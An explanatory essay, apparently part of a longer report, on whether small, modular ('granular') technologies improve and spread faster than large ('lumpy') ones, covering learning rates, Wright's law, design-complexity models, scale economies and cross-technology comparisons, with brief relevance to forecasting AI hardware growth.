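# Unit size and modularity as predictors of how fast technologies improve and spread

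## What granular and lumpy mean, and how improvement is measured

A solar panel delivers a few hundred watts of electricity in full sun and a large nuclear reactor about a billion, so it takes two or three million panels to match one reactor's peak output. Factories make hundreds of millions of nearly identical panels each year. Reactors come into service a few at a time, and engineers adapt most of them to the site and the national regulator's requirements. Panels have become far cheaper over the past few decades, but reactors mostly have not.

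Several groups of researchers have asked whether a technology's unit size is related to how fast it improves and spreads. In their data, technologies that come in small units tend to get cheaper and spread faster than those that come in large ones, though the real cause may be something else that small technologies have in common. The question matters for forecasting AI because AI needs both kinds. Chips and copies of a trained model are small and numerous, while chip factories, gigawatt data centers and power plants are among the largest things people build, and the slowest of these may limit how fast everything else can grow.

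### Granular, lumpy and three other properties

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, call a technology granular if it comes in many small, cheap units and people scale it up by adding more of them. They call it lumpy if it comes in a few large, expensive, indivisible units and engineers scale it up by making each one bigger. Technologies fall along a continuum from granular to lumpy, with cars and wind turbines somewhere between solar panels and nuclear reactors.

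A technology's place on the continuum depends on its unit size, which is the capacity or cost of the smallest complete unit that someone makes or buys. Capacity and cost give nearly the same ranking. Wilson and colleagues use megawatts per unit and dollars per unit interchangeably because, on logarithmic scales, the R² between them (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) is 0.84 and 0.97 in their two groups of energy technologies.

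Unit size is appealing largely because anyone can look it up, but a small unit is not necessarily modular or simple. Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of repeated parts that engineers can change without redesigning the rest. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) use a definition from the management scholars Baldwin and Clark, in which the elements inside a module connect strongly with one another and only weakly with elements outside it, so problems in one module tend to stay there. The opposite is bespoke work, tailored to one place or customer, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues put most nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams in that class. They concede that no generally accepted measure of modularity exists yet, and their own statistical test sorts projects into two groups by judgment.

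Design complexity is how strongly the parts of a design depend on one another. Malhotra and Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020) uses it as one of two axes for classifying low-carbon technologies. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview by David Roberts, Schmidt suggested testing for it by replacing one component with a better one and seeing how much else has to change. A bigger battery of the same voltage requires no other changes to a phone, but longer blades on a wind turbine put loads on the whole machine that it may not survive. A laptop counts as fairly simple despite its many components, because they interact in a few well-understood ways. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) quantifies the idea. In the simplest case, where every component affects the same number of others, design complexity is that number.

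Malhotra and Schmidt's other axis is the need for customization, meaning how much each unit must be adapted to its site, its user or the local rules. A solar module in India looks much like one in Switzerland. A rooftop solar system needs some adjustment to fit the roof. A building retrofit has to suit the building, the climate and the owner's taste, and a biomass power plant has to suit the fuel it will burn.

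Small unit size and modularity usually go together, which is why people merge them, but a technology can have one without the other. Handmade English shoes are tiny and cheap compared with a power plant and have few parts, but each pair fits only one customer, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues use them as an example of bespoke work. A long-distance pipeline can cost billions, but it repeats the same pipes, valves and pumps, and the same researchers class pipelines with solar farms as close to perfectly modular. The shoes therefore resemble a solar panel in size but a reactor in modularity, and the pipeline is the reverse. If a study records only unit size, it is hard to tell which of the two properties made a technology improve or spread faster.

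### What counts as one unit

Even unit size can be hard to define, because many technologies are made of units within units. Solar cells make up a panel, panels make up an array, and arrays make up a farm. Solar power is clearly granular at the level of the panel. The farm is harder to classify, because a 500-megawatt farm has half the capacity of a large reactor and a utility orders it as one very expensive project under a single contract. Whether it counts as granular depends on whether the buyer could just as well have stopped at 50 megawatts, which is usually the case.

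*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) assigns a unit size to each of 41 technologies. Where several units normally form one larger facility, as at many coal-fired stations, it uses the capacity of one typical generating unit. A station with four 500-megawatt units therefore has a unit size of 500 megawatts, not 2,000. This is a reasonable convention, and it treats coal the way one would want to treat solar, but someone studying how long a whole station takes to finance and build might fairly use the station's total capacity instead.

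Computing hardware is nested in the same way. An AI chip draws on the order of a kilowatt, a rack of them a hundred kilowatts or more, and the largest data centers around a gigawatt, so "AI hardware" can refer to units that differ in power by six orders of magnitude. A forecaster who believes that smaller units improve faster can justify nearly any prediction by choosing the level that suits it. The forecaster therefore has to choose the level before making the prediction, and the level has to fit the question. For example, the chip is the right unit for predicting what a calculation will cost but not when a new site will open.

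### Wright's law and the learning rate

The usual measure of improvement goes back to the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. In 1936, as Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, recount, Wright observed that every time the total number of aircraft built had doubled, the labor needed to build one more had fallen by 20%. Later researchers found similar patterns across whole industries. The general form, Wright's law, is

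C = C₀ · x^(−b)

where C is the cost of the next unit, C₀ the cost at the starting point, x the cumulative production since the technology began (as a multiple of its value at the starting point), and b a constant that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling happens. The percentage fall per doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

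For Wright's 20%, b is about 0.32. If costs rise as production accumulates, b and the learning rate are both negative, which researchers call negative learning. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes the plot of cost against cumulative production, which can have any shape, from Wright's law, the hypothesis that the plot follows this formula. The distinction matters because one can fit a learning rate to any plot, even one that bends.

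Small differences in the learning rate compound into large differences in cost. Sweerts and colleagues consider an energy technology that grows from 1 megawatt of cumulative capacity to 1 terawatt, a millionfold increase or about 20 doublings, which they describe as common for technologies that succeed. At a learning rate of 4%, the final cost is 0.96^20, or 44% of the original. At 20%, it is 0.8^20, or a little over 1%. The technology with the lower learning rate ends up 38 times as expensive as the other, and installing the first terawatt of it costs 25 times as much in total.

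The learning rate also depends on how C and x are measured. Ouassou and colleagues list cost per kilowatt, cost per unit and cost per unit of electricity as common choices for C, and gigawatts, numbers of units and total energy produced as choices for x. For example, a wind turbine that costs the same per kilowatt as its predecessor but runs for more hours of the year shows progress in cost per unit of electricity but not in cost per kilowatt. For this reason, *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* uses separate learning rates for construction cost, running cost, output per unit of capacity and lifetime, which together determine what a unit of electricity costs.

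The nesting problem also applies here. Suppose panels make up half the cost of a solar farm and have a learning rate of 20%, while the other half (land, labor, permits) never gets cheaper. After ten doublings, the panels cost 89% less, but the farm costs only 45% less. The farm's learning rate falls from 10% at the first doubling to about 2% at the tenth, because the panels have become a small share of the total cost. Something like this happens in electrolyzers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In one analysis that Ouassou and colleagues review, a fast-improving metal plate fell from 51% of the cost of a cell to 24% after production had grown a thousandfold.

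Forecasters must also decide which products share a curve, and that choice can change which technology is projected to be cheaper, even at the same learning rate. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, projected the cost of the core component of two electrolyzer types, an old alkaline design and a newer one with a membrane, assuming in both cases a 20% learning rate and the same future construction. If the two types share one curve, the membrane type starts from about 24 gigawatts of existing capacity, nearly all of it alkaline, so new construction adds few doublings and the membrane type stays more expensive than Western-made alkaline machines. If the membrane type has its own curve, it starts from a much smaller base, doubles quickly, and eventually becomes cheaper than the alkaline type.

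### Decline per year

A learning rate has no clock in it. To get a yearly figure one needs to know how often cumulative production doubles:

annual decline = 1 − (1 − learning rate)^(doublings per year)

A technology with a 20% learning rate whose cumulative production doubles every five years gets about 4% cheaper each year. One with an 8% learning rate whose cumulative production doubles every year gets 8% cheaper each year. Costs can therefore fall quickly either because each doubling cuts them a lot or because doublings happen often, and small units might help with either. For example, a solar panel factory can double its output in far less time than it takes to build a nuclear reactor.

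The formula can also be used to check published numbers. For solar panels, Flyvbjerg and colleagues give a learning rate of 20%, a doubling of production about every three years, and a 90% fall in cost over a decade. That learning rate and doubling time imply that cost falls about 7% a year, or roughly half in ten years. A 90% fall at the same learning rate would take about ten doublings. Either cost fell much faster in that decade than the 20% rate implies, or production doubled more often than every three years.

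It is hard to establish that production causes the decline in cost, even though the formula suggests it does. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Wright's law with a rule in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, regardless of production. (They call this rule Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips.) The two rules are mathematically indistinguishable when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. It mostly did in their data on 51 products and technologies, so the rules forecast about equally well. Lower costs can also increase production, since a cheaper product sells more. Research spending and the price of materials matter too, and a simple learning rate combines all these effects. The learning rate summarizes what happened to a technology reasonably well, but using it to predict what a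 government would gain by buying twice as many units requires assuming that production drives cost.

### Diffusion time

Besides cost, Wilson and colleagues use another measure of speed, diffusion time, which is the number of years a technology takes to go from 1% to 50% of its market. This excludes the years in the laboratory and in the first niche markets, so the count has not begun for a technology such as fusion power, which has no market share.

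Cheaper products generally spread sooner, but falling costs and fast diffusion do not always go together. Cars are fairly granular, yet they have the longest diffusion time in Wilson and colleagues' sample because they needed roads and a reorganization of daily life around them. Nuclear power and the equipment that removes sulfur from power-plant smoke both had strongly negative learning rates but still spread, with heavy government support.

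### Two kinds of scale economy

"Economies of scale" can mean two nearly opposite things in this subject. Unit scale economies are savings per unit of capacity from building larger units. For example, one big boiler needs less steel and fewer operators per megawatt than ten small ones. Manufacturing scale economies are savings per unit from making more units in larger factories. Wilson and colleagues cite a study that attributes almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of US coal power between 1908 and 1970 to larger plants. They cite another that attributes over a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules from 2001 to 2012 to roughly tenfold growth in the output of the factories.

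Unit scale economies can be mistaken for learning. If a country with ten 100-megawatt plants adds one of 1,000 megawatts at 15% less per megawatt, cumulative capacity doubles and the ordinary learning rate comes out at 15%. But the builders have completed only one more plant and may have learned nothing from the first ten. To avoid this error, Wilson and colleagues also calculate a descaled learning rate, which removes the savings from larger units and counts doublings in the number of units built.

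The descaled rate still includes economies of scale in manufacturing, which can be large for granular products. Sweerts and colleagues point out that batteries, fuel cells and solar modules all benefit from being made in large factories. A solar panel small enough for one person to carry may be cheap partly because it was made in a plant that only a very large company can afford to build.

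## Theory: why many small units might learn faster, and why one large unit can be cheaper

Wright's law does not explain why solar panels should have a higher learning rate than reactors. One family of explanations starts with how engineers improve a design. They use a good deal of trial and error, which works far better on one part at a time than on many at once.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone who can test only the whole combination needs about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the same person needs only about 500 tries, because each dial can be solved separately, whatever the settings of the other nine.

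### A model of trial and error

McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik built a model of technological progress on a similar idea in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In the model a technology has n components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is their sum. Changing any component alters the cost of d components, namely itself and d − 1 others. (A heavier motor, for example, might need a stronger frame.) Improvement consists of repeating four steps:

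1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of d components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise, keep the old design.

The case of a single component is easy to work out. Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the current cost is c. A new cost then beats the current one with probability c, and the ones that do average c/2, so a success lowers the cost by c/2 on average. If t is the number of attempts so far, the expected change per attempt is

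dc/dt ≈ −c · (c/2) = −c²/2

and the solution eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. (The exact average is 1/(1 + t). The shortcut gets the slope right but ends up with a cost twice too high.) Each success halves the cost, on average, and also halves the chance that the next attempt will succeed. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten works, and at 0.01, one in a hundred. Every halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, and cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of attempts doubles. This is Wright's law with attempts in place of production.

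At 50% per doubling, though, it is much faster than most real technologies. The full model has two reasons for slower progress. One is that very low costs may be rarer than the even spread implies. A number γ describes this: the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, at least for small c. With γ = 1 the draws are as above, while with γ = 3 each halving of the cost makes the next success eight times rarer. The other reason is that components interact. When an attempt redraws d costs at once, none of them can come out high if the total is to fall, so the chance of success shrinks in proportion to c^(γd). The same reasoning as before then gives

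dc/dt ≈ −K · c^(γd + 1)

where K is a constant, and after many attempts

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The exponent b in Wright's law is therefore 1/(γd), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1/(γd)). With γ = 3, which gives independent components the typical learning rate of about 20%, connections make a large difference:

| Components affected by each change (d) | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost | Learning rate per doubling of attempts | Cost left after 20 doublings |
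|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8-fold | 21% | 1% |
| 2 | 64-fold | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 4,096-fold | 6% | 31% |

Only the product γd affects the slope, and γ is very hard to measure independently. A technology with an 11% learning rate could have components that interact in pairs and are moderately hard to improve (d = 2, γ = 3), or independent components that are very hard to improve (d = 1, γ = 6). Its cost history alone is not enough to tell which.

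### Bottlenecks

In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect none. Engineers can improve a component by working on it directly or by working on another component that affects it. The route with the smallest cluster succeeds most often, so it determines how fast the component improves. As the other components get cheaper, the slowest-improving one makes up more and more of the total cost. Eventually the whole technology improves no faster than that component. To calculate the design complexity d* in the exponent, one finds the size of the smallest cluster through which each component can improve and takes the largest of these sizes.

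A hypothetical machine has ten parts, nine of which affect only themselves. The tenth is a shared frame, and changing it also alters three other parts. The nine can each improve alone, but the frame can improve only in a cluster of four, so d* is 4. With γ = 3, the machine's long-run learning rate is 6%, even though the nine could improve at 21%. More work on the nine would not change the machine's rate. Redesigning the frame so that the other parts no longer depend on it would raise the rate to 21%.

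A single bottleneck also makes progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design in which the slowest component had a smallest cluster of four and the next slowest had a smallest cluster of two. Total cost stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply whenever an attempt to improve the slowest component succeeded. In another design, four components tied for slowest, and the cost fell smoothly because their lucky and unlucky periods averaged out. A forecaster who fitted a learning rate to one of the flat stretches would conclude that the technology had stopped improving.

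### Connections matter, not size

The exponent does not depend on the number of components. A design with ten times as many parts needs about ten times as many attempts to halve its cost the first time, because each attempt changes only one cluster. In the long run, however, each doubling of attempts lowers its cost by the same percentage as in the smaller design. The model does not include size in megawatts or dollars. It therefore gives a reason to expect loosely connected technologies to improve quickly, but small ones only if they are also loosely connected. A long-distance pipeline made of repeated, nearly independent parts should improve faster than a pocket-sized device in which every part affects every other.

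Larger units may also have parts that depend more on one another. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, recount the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument about why chips are easier to divide into independent parts than machines that handle a lot of power. A chip processes information at very low power, so its designers can make each component draw almost nothing from the one before it. Doing this in a high-power machine would waste energy, so engineers have to match the parts to one another. High power also has side effects that designers must predict and contain, and limits on weight and space push them to give one part several jobs. Dahlgren (2014), in *Rescaling Capital*, adds that a small chemical reactor can lose the heat of a reaction through its walls, while a large one generally needs internal heat exchangers. If such cases are typical,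 small units may learn faster because they are simpler, and unit size is a rough stand-in for design complexity.

Testing the model requires knowing which parts of a technology affect which others. Engineers can map this by interviewing each part's designers, but that is expensive, and the measured complexity depends on whether they map whole subsystems or individual parts. Basnet and Magee found a published map for only one of the 27 technologies they wanted to compare, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents to find words that often accompany a conflict between parts, such as "prevent," narrowed the list to six, and counted these in each technology's patents. The technologies improved by between 3% and 65% a year, and the correlation between that rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56.

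This is the direction the model predicts, and it means the word count accounts for about 30% of the variation. But the words measure interaction only loosely. Basnet and Magee give an example of a misleading use from a patent on screening luggage with CT scanners, where "problem" refers to the slowness of most CT methods. Inventors may also write more about problems in any field where progress is hard, in which case the count partly measures γ.

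### Attempts are not units

The model's horizontal axis is the number of attempts at improvement, which nobody records. Researchers usually substitute cumulative production, and sometimes investment, research spending or time, but none of these matches it very closely. A factory that makes a million identical panels has tried one design, unless its engineers change something along the way. Reactor designers can test thousands of changes on a computer without building any of them.

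In this model, small units therefore help only if making more of them leads to more attempts. Even then, their learning rate need not be higher. Suppose a small technology and a large one both have d = 1 and γ = 3, and the small one gets 1,000 times as many attempts for every megawatt installed. Once both have installed the same capacity, the small one's cost, as a fraction of its starting cost, will be about a tenth of the large one's, because 1,000^(1/3) is 10. But doubling capacity doubles the attempts for both, so both have a learning rate of 21%. The extra attempts move the small technology further down the curve without making the curve steeper. For a higher learning rate, its components would have to be less tightly connected or easier to improve, or its attempts would have to grow faster than production.

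The model also leaves out much of what engineers do. They learn from failed attempts instead of drawing again at random, and they can rearrange a design so that its parts interact less, which would lower d over time. In the model, costs can fall indefinitely toward zero, but a real panel's cost can't, because it always needs some glass.

### Cheap mistakes and replaceable modules

Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, argue that many industries should reverse the trend toward ever larger units. Part of their case, as Sweerts and colleagues summarize it, is that mass-producing small units gives engineers more chances to introduce new ideas and makes it easier to scrap a bad design early. A company that releases a new solar panel every year can try a change and drop it from the next model if it fails, whereas one that completes a reactor once a decade has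 far fewer chances to experiment, and its mistakes may stay in service for 40 years. Dahlgren and colleagues add that during long gaps between large projects, a firm can lose some of what it has learned because experienced workers leave.

According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, the value of running several design efforts in parallel depends on the expected result of the best one. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 trials is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a single trial, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 better. Cheap trials are therefore worth running, but the returns diminish, since the last 90 trials add less than the first 10.

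Modules make partial success possible, which Simon illustrated with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins these in tens, and joins ten of the results into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work with each call. Simon calculated that, with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. According to MIT teaching notes, Nancy Lynch noticed that the calculation is wrong by a factor of two. Redoing it gives about 2,000.

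The story is about assembling a known design, but something similar holds for improving one. In their 2000 book *Design Rules*, Baldwin and Clark treat a new version of a module as a financial option, because the company can adopt the new version if it is better and ignore it if it is worse. Suppose a company redesigns a whole product once, with even odds of making it better or worse. If it keeps only a successful redesign, the expected gain is about 0.4 standard deviations of the possible outcomes. Now suppose the product consists of 25 independent modules with the same total uncertainty. Each module's redesign has a standard deviation one fifth as large, but the company can decide separately whether to keep each one. The expected gain is 25 × 0.4/5, or 2 standard deviations, which is five times as much. In general, splitting a product into m such modules multiplies the gain by √m.

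Creating modules also takes work up front, because engineers have to agree in advance on how the parts will fit together. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, add up the option values of all the modules and subtract the cost of this work to decide whether a modular design is worthwhile. Modules can also be too small. In the simulations in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, too much integration slowed adaptation, but excessively small modules could prevent improvement entirely, because the design cycled through changes without getting better. This could happen if two teams worked separately on parts that affect each other and each kept undoing the other's progress.

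### The 0.6 rule

If small units have all these advantages, it may seem odd that engineers spent most of the last century making power plants, chemical plants and mining trucks bigger. They had a good reason, which is that the cost of a unit usually grows more slowly than its capacity:

cost of a unit ∝ capacity^α

Dahlgren gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the exponent α, and engineers call the relationship the 0.6 rule, the 0.7 rule or the two-thirds rule. When α is 0.6, a unit with twice the capacity costs about 52% more, or 24% less per unit of capacity. A unit with ten times the capacity costs four times as much, or 60% less per unit of capacity.

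The exponent varies by technology. *Theory and evidence for using the economy-of-scale law in power plant economics* reports that most of the engineering studies it covers put the exponent at 0.7 to 0.9 for coal plants and 0.4 to 0.6 for nuclear plants, for capacities between 400 and 1,000 megawatts. The exponent also changes with size, so the rule holds only over a limited range. *Scaling Laws In Process Engineering*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advises estimating how the cost of each part of a plant scales and then combining the estimates. If half of a plant's cost is fixed and the other half grows in proportion to capacity, the exponent starts at 0.5 and climbs toward 1 as the plant gets larger, because the fixed cost becomes a smaller share of the total.

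Many textbooks and papers explain the rule by geometry. Doubling every dimension of a tank multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four. If capacity is proportional to volume and cost to surface area, α is 2/3. Dahlgren objects that this fails for structures under load. A pressure vessel twice as large in every dimension needs walls twice as thick to hold the same pressure, so it takes eight times as much steel to hold eight times the volume. Where the structure's own weight matters, it needs even more material, which is why an elephant's bones are thicker for its size than a mouse's. The objection is weaker for equipment whose walls are thicker than the load requires, such as a small tank made from standard sheet metal. Still, it suggests that much of the saving comes from costs that hardly depend on size, such as design work, control equipment and labor.

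Small units may be able to save on those costs in other ways. A factory can spread the cost of one design over a million units, and software can monitor thousands of machines at once. Dahlgren compared the running costs of US coal, nuclear and two kinds of gas generators. In three of the four groups, larger generators were slightly cheaper to run, but the advantage disappeared or reversed once he subtracted labor costs. Automation might therefore remove most of that advantage, although it has costs of its own.

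Dahlgren's adviser, Klaus Lackner, liked to compare a car engine with a thermal power plant. Both turn fuel into mechanical work, and the power plant's generator is about 1,000 times as powerful. By the 0.6 rule, the car engine should cost about 16 times as much per kilowatt, but it costs about a hundredth as much, $10 against $1,000. The comparison favors the engine, which lasts perhaps a few thousand hours, while a power plant can run that long in a year. But durability seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, and mass production may explain some of the rest, since car factories make engines by the million.

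### One large unit against N small ones

The two effects can be set against each other directly. Suppose a buyer can get the same capacity from one large unit or from N small ones, and the first small unit costs 1. By the 0.6 rule, the large unit costs N^0.6, which is N^(−0.4) per unit of capacity. The first small unit is therefore N^0.4 times as expensive per unit of capacity, or 6.3 times for N = 100. Learning brings the cost of the Nth small unit down to N^(−b), so it matches the large unit when

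N^(−b) = N^(−0.4), or b = 0.4

This is a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.4), or about 24%. The rate is the same whether the large unit equals ten small ones or a million, because doubling N doubles the size of the large unit but also gives the makers of small units one more doubling of experience.

However, the buyer has to pay for all N units, including the expensive early ones. At a learning rate of 24%, a hundred small units cost about 60% more in total than the large unit, even though the last of them costs the same per unit of capacity. For the average small unit to break even, the sum 1 + 2^(−b) + 3^(−b) + … + N^(−b) has to equal N^0.6, and this takes a higher learning rate:

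| Small units replacing one large unit (N) | Learning rate for the last unit to break even | Learning rate for the average unit to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 38% |
| 100 | 24% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 26% |

Dahlgren and colleagues make the well-known claim that learning in mass production generally matches the savings from larger units. In his thesis, Dahlgren bases this on a scale exponent of about 0.7 and a learning rate of 20%, roughly the average he found for small technologies. With that exponent, a learning rate of only 19% makes the last small unit as cheap per unit of capacity as the large one, so the claim holds for the last unit. But comparing only the exponents leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − b) in the total cost of the small units, where b is the learning exponent. This factor reflects the expensive early units. When it is included, a thousand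 small units at a 20% learning rate cost about 26% more than one large unit of the same total capacity.

### What decides the contest

The result depends heavily on α. The last small unit breaks even at a learning rate of 7% to 19% with the engineering estimates of α for coal plants (0.7 to 0.9), and at 24% to 34% with those for nuclear plants (0.4 to 0.6). These estimates come from plants of 400 megawatts or more, so applying them to a unit a hundred times smaller is a guess. A very small unit might cost more than the rule implies because it needs the same controls as a large one, or it might cost less because it can do without some parts.

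The calculation also assumes that nobody builds a second large unit. If the market needs many, large units get cheaper with experience too, and the gap between the two learning rates matters more than the 24% threshold. For example, suppose N is 100, small units have a learning rate of 20%, and large units have one of 10%. When the small units have matched the capacity of the first large one, the latest small unit still costs 43% more per unit of capacity. But each further doubling of capacity cuts the cost of small units by 20% and of large ones by only 10%. Once each type has reached the capacity of about eight large units, the next small unit is cheaper per unit of capacity than the next large one. Small units can therefore become cheaper for an industry even if a large unit is cheaper for a single project, provided someone pays for the early small units.

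The formula treats the first small unit in the project as the first one ever made. If the manufacturer has already sold 1,000, another 1,000 is only one doubling, so the cost falls by the learning rate only once. But today's price already reflects the earlier learning, so the buyer should start from that price rather than the price of a hypothetical first unit.

Unit size also affects costs and benefits beyond the purchase price. A site with one large unit loses all its output when that unit fails, and only a second unit of the same size can fully replace it. A site with 20 small units can cover the failure of any one of them with a single spare, which adds 5% to the capacity. Dahlgren points out that manufacturers could also accept lower reliability in each small unit and save on quality control. This works only if units fail independently, but identical units may share a defect. Small units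 may also need more wiring and installation work, and those costs may not fall as factories make more units.

Engineers can sometimes combine the two strategies by starting small and scaling up later. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, found that energy technologies grew in unit size only after an often long period of experimentation with many smaller units. Starting small lets engineers make mistakes when they cost less and then save money by building larger units, as the builders of coal plants did for much of the twentieth century. Wilson considers it risky for governments to push for large jumps in unit size before this experimentation.

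## Comparisons across technologies: learning rates, diffusion and cost overruns

Researchers have compared dozens of technologies, and hundreds or thousands of construction projects, to see whether small technologies have improved faster than large ones. Small units usually do better in these comparisons, but size explains only part of the differences, and some technologies perform very differently from what their size would predict.

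### Learning rates of 41 energy technologies

Sweerts and colleagues collected published learning rates for their 41 energy technologies, which range from home appliances to hydroelectric dams, and plotted them against unit size on a logarithmic scale. When a technology had several published rates, they used the average or the rate covering the longest period. On the best-fit line, the learning rate is 1.5 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in unit size. A 10-kilowatt unit has an expected learning rate of about 17%, and a 100-megawatt unit about 11%. If two technologies with these rates start at the same cost and both go through 20 doublings, the one with the lower rate ends up four times as expensive.

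Unit size accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation in learning rates (R² = 0.22), so individual technologies scatter widely around the line. Central air conditioners have the highest rate, at 39%. Pumped hydroelectric storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, has the lowest, at −2%, and its units are among the largest in the sample.

| What the technology does | Number of technologies | Mean learning rate (95% confidence) | Lowest and highest |
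|---|---|---|---|
| Uses energy (appliances, vehicles, heating) | 18 | 20% (±5) | 6% and 39% |
| Stores or converts it (batteries, electrolyzers, fuel cells, pumped hydro) | 11 | 14% (±5) | −2% and 30% |
| Supplies it (power plants, wind turbines, solar panels) | 12 | 10% (±4) | 3% and 23% |

(Sweerts and colleagues also give a rate of 1% for hydroelectric plants, which contradicts their own minimum of 3% for supply technologies.)

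Size and purpose are hard to separate in this sample because most technologies that use energy are small and most that supply it are large. The fitted line predicts that the learning rate of a 1-kilowatt appliance will be 7.5 percentage points higher than that of a 100-megawatt power plant. The actual gap between the average demand technology and the average supply technology is 10 points, even though the supply group includes solar panels, so something besides size may be raising the rates of demand technologies. Eight of the ten technologies with learning rates above 20% use energy. The other two, solar panels (23%) and lithium-ion batteries for electronics (30%), favor size as the explanation because they are much smaller than most other technologies in their groups.

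Sweerts and colleagues found little or no relation between learning rates and the total capacity installed so far, which counts against the idea that the technologies with high learning rates are simply those deployed least. They are cautious about their other findings because the studies they drew on calculated learning rates in different ways. Fitting a separate line to each of the three groups gave them further reason to doubt comparisons across groups.

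### Nine measures and their exceptions

Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies on a wider set of measures, plotting some against capacity per unit and others against cost per unit. They plotted learning rates against capacity per unit, which ranged from roughly a milliwatt to a gigawatt.

| Measure | Smaller or cheaper units have | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional learning rate | higher rates | 0.33 |
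| Descaled learning rate | higher rates | 0.33 |
| Diffusion time | shorter times | 0.22 |
| Technical lifetime | shorter lives | 0.80 |
| Number of component parts | fewer parts | 0.77 |
| Possible savings from better efficiency | larger savings | 0.35 |
| Jobs per unit of energy | more jobs | 0.78 |
| Benefits of public research relative to its cost | higher benefits | about 0.5 |
| Equality of access among households | more equal access | 0.26 and 0.64 (two groups) |

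The relationship between unit size and learning rates is about as strong after Wilson and colleagues "descale" the data by removing the savings from building larger units, so those savings do not seem to produce it. But the two results cover different samples. The published R² values and significance levels imply about 31 technologies in the conventional comparison and only about 15 in the descaled one.

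The result for diffusion time, which covers roughly 35 technologies, is weaker. Wilson and colleagues attribute the faster spread of cheaper technologies to access to money. A household can buy a cheap device out of savings, while an expensive plant needs specialized lenders and ties up funds that its owner could have used elsewhere. In the 1960s, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that new industrial processes spread faster if they required a smaller investment, and if firms expected them to be more profitable. Wilson and colleagues list profitability among the factors missing from their comparison.

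The measures with the highest R² have less to do with speed. It is not very surprising that expensive equipment lasts longer and has more parts. The part count is also a poor guide to design complexity, since a technology can have many parts that barely affect one another. The figure for jobs seems to be based on only six kinds of facility. Neither group of technologies gave a statistically significant result for equality of access at the 5% level.

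The main outliers are cars, which spread slowly despite being fairly granular, and nuclear power and flue-gas desulfurization (the removal of sulfur from power-plant smoke), which have strongly negative learning rates. The last two are large, so their poor learning fits the general pattern, but in a sample of about 15 they also account for much of it. In the talk *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation*, Wilson (2023) used desulfurization as an analogy for capturing carbon dioxide from power plants and concluded that rapid cost reductions through learning are unrealistic for lumpy technologies.

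One condition Wilson and colleagues attach to their findings is that a small technology must be able to do the large one's job. Solar panels can replace much of what a nuclear plant does, but there is no granular substitute for a long-haul flight or a steel mill. Even where a substitute exists, it may provide a different service. A solar lantern and a grid connection both count as access to electricity, but only the grid connection can run a refrigerator or a workshop.

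Small technologies also depend on large systems that change slowly. People replace boilers and consumer products within years, while roads and buildings can last for centuries. Electric cars need charging stations, which can be built one at a time, but small machines that capture carbon dioxide need pipelines and storage sites, which are expensive and hard to build in small steps. Wilson named this infrastructure as a limit on how fast carbon capture could grow, even if the capture machines were granular.

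Mass production also requires agreement on a standard design, and an industry can get stuck with a poor one, as railways have with their track gauges. Managing millions of units takes coordination, and short-lived products create waste. Politics can favor small or large technologies. Governments have often supported large, indivisible projects because the projects are visible and their investors want someone to share the risk.

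### Sorting by complexity and customization instead

According to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt's *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* reviewed the learning rates of 12 low-carbon technologies and explained the differences by design complexity and the need for customization. The paper classifies designs as simple, design-intensive or complex, and products as standardized, mass-customized (a common core with local adjustments) or fully customized, which gives a grid of nine squares.

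Malhotra and Schmidt group the squares into three types. Type 1 is the square for simple, standardized technologies, which they expect to have the highest learning rates. Type 2 covers the three adjacent squares, for technologies that are design-intensive, mass-customized or both. Type 3 covers the remaining five, for those that are complex, fully customized or both. The placements below come from their interview with Roberts, and the unit sizes are typical values.

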